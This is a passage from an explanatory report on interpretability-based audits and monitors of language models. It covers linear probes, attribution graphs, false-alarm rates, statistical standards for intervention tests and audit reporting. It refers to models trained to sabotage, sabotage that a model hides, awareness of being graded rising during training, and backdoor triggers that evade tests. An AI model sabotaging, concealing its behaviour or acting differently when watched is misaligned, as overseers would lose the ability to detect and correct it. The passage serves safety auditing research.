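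The audits relied heavily on behavioural tests, so this failure isn't specific to linear tools. But it shows that a clean audit can establish little about situations nobody tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a more direct check, from January 2026, of whether the company's audits could catch models trained to sabotage it openly. The audits caught them, but a model that hid its sabotage would be a much harder test.

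### Probes and features as monitors

A monitor checks a model's activations while the model runs and flags signs of trouble. Monitors usually use simpler methods than attribution graphs, because they only have to detect a concept, not explain how the model computed it. For example, developers can run a linear probe on far more text than anyone could study with graphs.

Anthropic automatically monitored the model's activations for unstated awareness of misbehaving or of being graded. Awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it monitored activations at large scale on reinforcement learning transcripts.

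According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, the SAE covered a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to find features that affected the output. This is a practical way to find candidates, but it can miss features whose gradient is near zero even though a larger change to them would affect the output.

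Some probes, such as those for planted instructions, do well on new data, but Oldfield and colleagues' linear probes for harmful prompts all got clearly worse. Developers therefore have to measure a probe's performance on the kind of text the monitor will process.

Even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a probe detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, the probe catches 95 of them and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The probe can still help auditors choose which conversations to examine more closely. But the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a conversation is safe, especially if the conversation is unlike the training data.

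Attribution graphs can also serve as input to a monitor. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, built a graph for each line of code that Gemma 2 2B wrote and trained a classifier to predict from the graph's shape whether the line was correct. One of its inputs was the ratio of the influence of error nodes to that of features:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{errors}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}{\sum_{u \in \text{features}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

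where $w_{uv}$ is the edge from node $u$ to node $v$. The classifier did better than methods that used only the model's outputs or simpler internal signals. This use doesn't require the edges to be accurate, as long as graphs of correct and incorrect code differ in a consistent way. But a high $\eta$ may only mean that the input is unfamiliar to the transcoders, so it isn't direct evidence of bad reasoning.

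Monitors have become more important as written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact, which is the aim of circuit tracing. Over the past year, the team has shifted its priorities towards monitoring activations, investigating the causes of bad behaviour, and other work likely to help within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025 and explains it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

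Linear methods are still part of this work. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved Jacobian lens. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, average the Jacobians in each cluster, and combine the averages using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, but it identified the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

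A tool like this can help an auditor find a concept worth investigating. An investigation into causes must also establish how the concept affected what the model did.

### Can interventions establish a mechanism?

The main defence of attribution graphs is that researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them in the original model. In the Dallas example, replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer to "Sacramento", which probably would not have happened if the graph had been wrong about the Texas features.

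Šekrst and Geld object that researchers judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, even though different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They accept that interventions help, because the effect appears in the original model and doesn't depend on the transcoder's account. But the features that researchers change still come from the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld call the Dallas experiment the best available standard, with this limit.

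More interventions can narrow the range of possible mechanisms if researchers test cases where those mechanisms would produce different results. An audit that changes only one feature at a time may be unable to distinguish a simple sum from an AND feature, however many tests it includes.

Interventions also don't prove that a label is right. Šekrst and Geld discuss experiments in which a measure of evaluation awareness changed as expected when researchers steered the model or made prompts more realistic. A feature for artificial-sounding prompts would respond the same way, so the experiments show that the model represents some difference between tests and real use, but not that it represents the belief that it is being tested. The same caution applies to claims that a model is aware of doing wrong.

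How much these failures matter depends on the claim. A developer who wants to reduce a behaviour may only need to know that changing a feature reduces it, but one who says that the model acted from a particular motive needs evidence against other explanations. Šekrst and Geld also warn that a regulator might clear a model because a tool produced no worrying explanation, when the tool may simply have failed to produce one.

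### A statistical standard for intervention tests

Reports of interventions often give a single score without saying how uncertain it is or which interventions it covers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a method for making such claims precise. The researcher defines the quantity of interest as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\left[Y(X,I)\right]$$

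where $X$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. For an attribution graph, $Y$ could be 1 if the graph predicts an effect to within 20% and 0 if it doesn't. $\theta$ would then be the share of effects that the graph predicts this well.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the measured average is within

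$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 0.043. But researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when these seem good enough, which makes the formula invalid. Asiaee's simplest alternative stays valid however often they look, but widens the margin at 1,000 tests to 0.095. A more efficient version reached the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer tests in his experiments.

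A claim that features interact linearly depends on the interventions used to test it. Suppose an explanation has 20 parts and each test replaces every part with probability 0.1. A typical test then changes two parts, which can have one pairwise joint effect. If the probability is 0.5, a typical test changes ten parts, which can have 45 pairwise joint effects. A linear description could score well at 0.1 and badly at 0.5, and both scores would be correct.

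Auditors can also concentrate on likely failures without distorting the average. If an intervention makes up 1% of the stated distribution but 10% of the tests, each of its results counts for a tenth as much. To keep the weights from becoming too large, auditors always draw some tests from the stated distribution.

Asiaee tried the method on small image classifiers and on a GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence. The method confirmed some claims of high fidelity and showed that some apparent differences between methods weren't statistically supported. It can't correct a badly chosen score, and its guarantee covers only the stated inputs and interventions. An average score of 0.99 is compatible with complete failure on one prompt in a hundred, which could be the prompt that matters most.

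Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework with five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims. Among the risks of using interpretability methods for safety, they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

### What an audit should report

The failures of linear tools suggest some minimum information that an audit should include when it relies on them:

- The share left unexplained. Auditors should give completeness and replacement scores for the audited prompts, before and after pruning. Scores on ordinary text may be much better than scores on the unusual prompts that an audit is most concerned with.
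- The treatment of attention. If the graphs freeze attention, auditors should test whether the behaviour changes when they restore only the attention patterns from a harmless prompt. If it does, they need to trace the attention scores as well.
- The interventions. Auditors should state which features they changed, by how much, and whether they changed them separately or together. They should run these tests in the original model without freezing attention or normalisation, compare the results with changes to unrelated features, and report the size of effects as well as their ranking.
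- The depth. Predictions become less accurate over many layers, so auditors should report accuracy at several distances, including at the output.
- The prompts. Auditors should say how they chose the prompts, how many they studied, and which ones they left out because the graphs were uninformative.

Auditors who claim that a behaviour is absent should also state an upper limit on how often it could occur. If they test 2,000 randomly chosen prompts and never see it, they can say with 95% confidence that it occurs on less than 0.15% of prompts from that source. They should also report how often the same audit finds the problem in models trained to have it. Neither figure covers behaviour triggered by a secret phrase that isn't in the prompts, or kinds of hidden goals that the test models didn't have.
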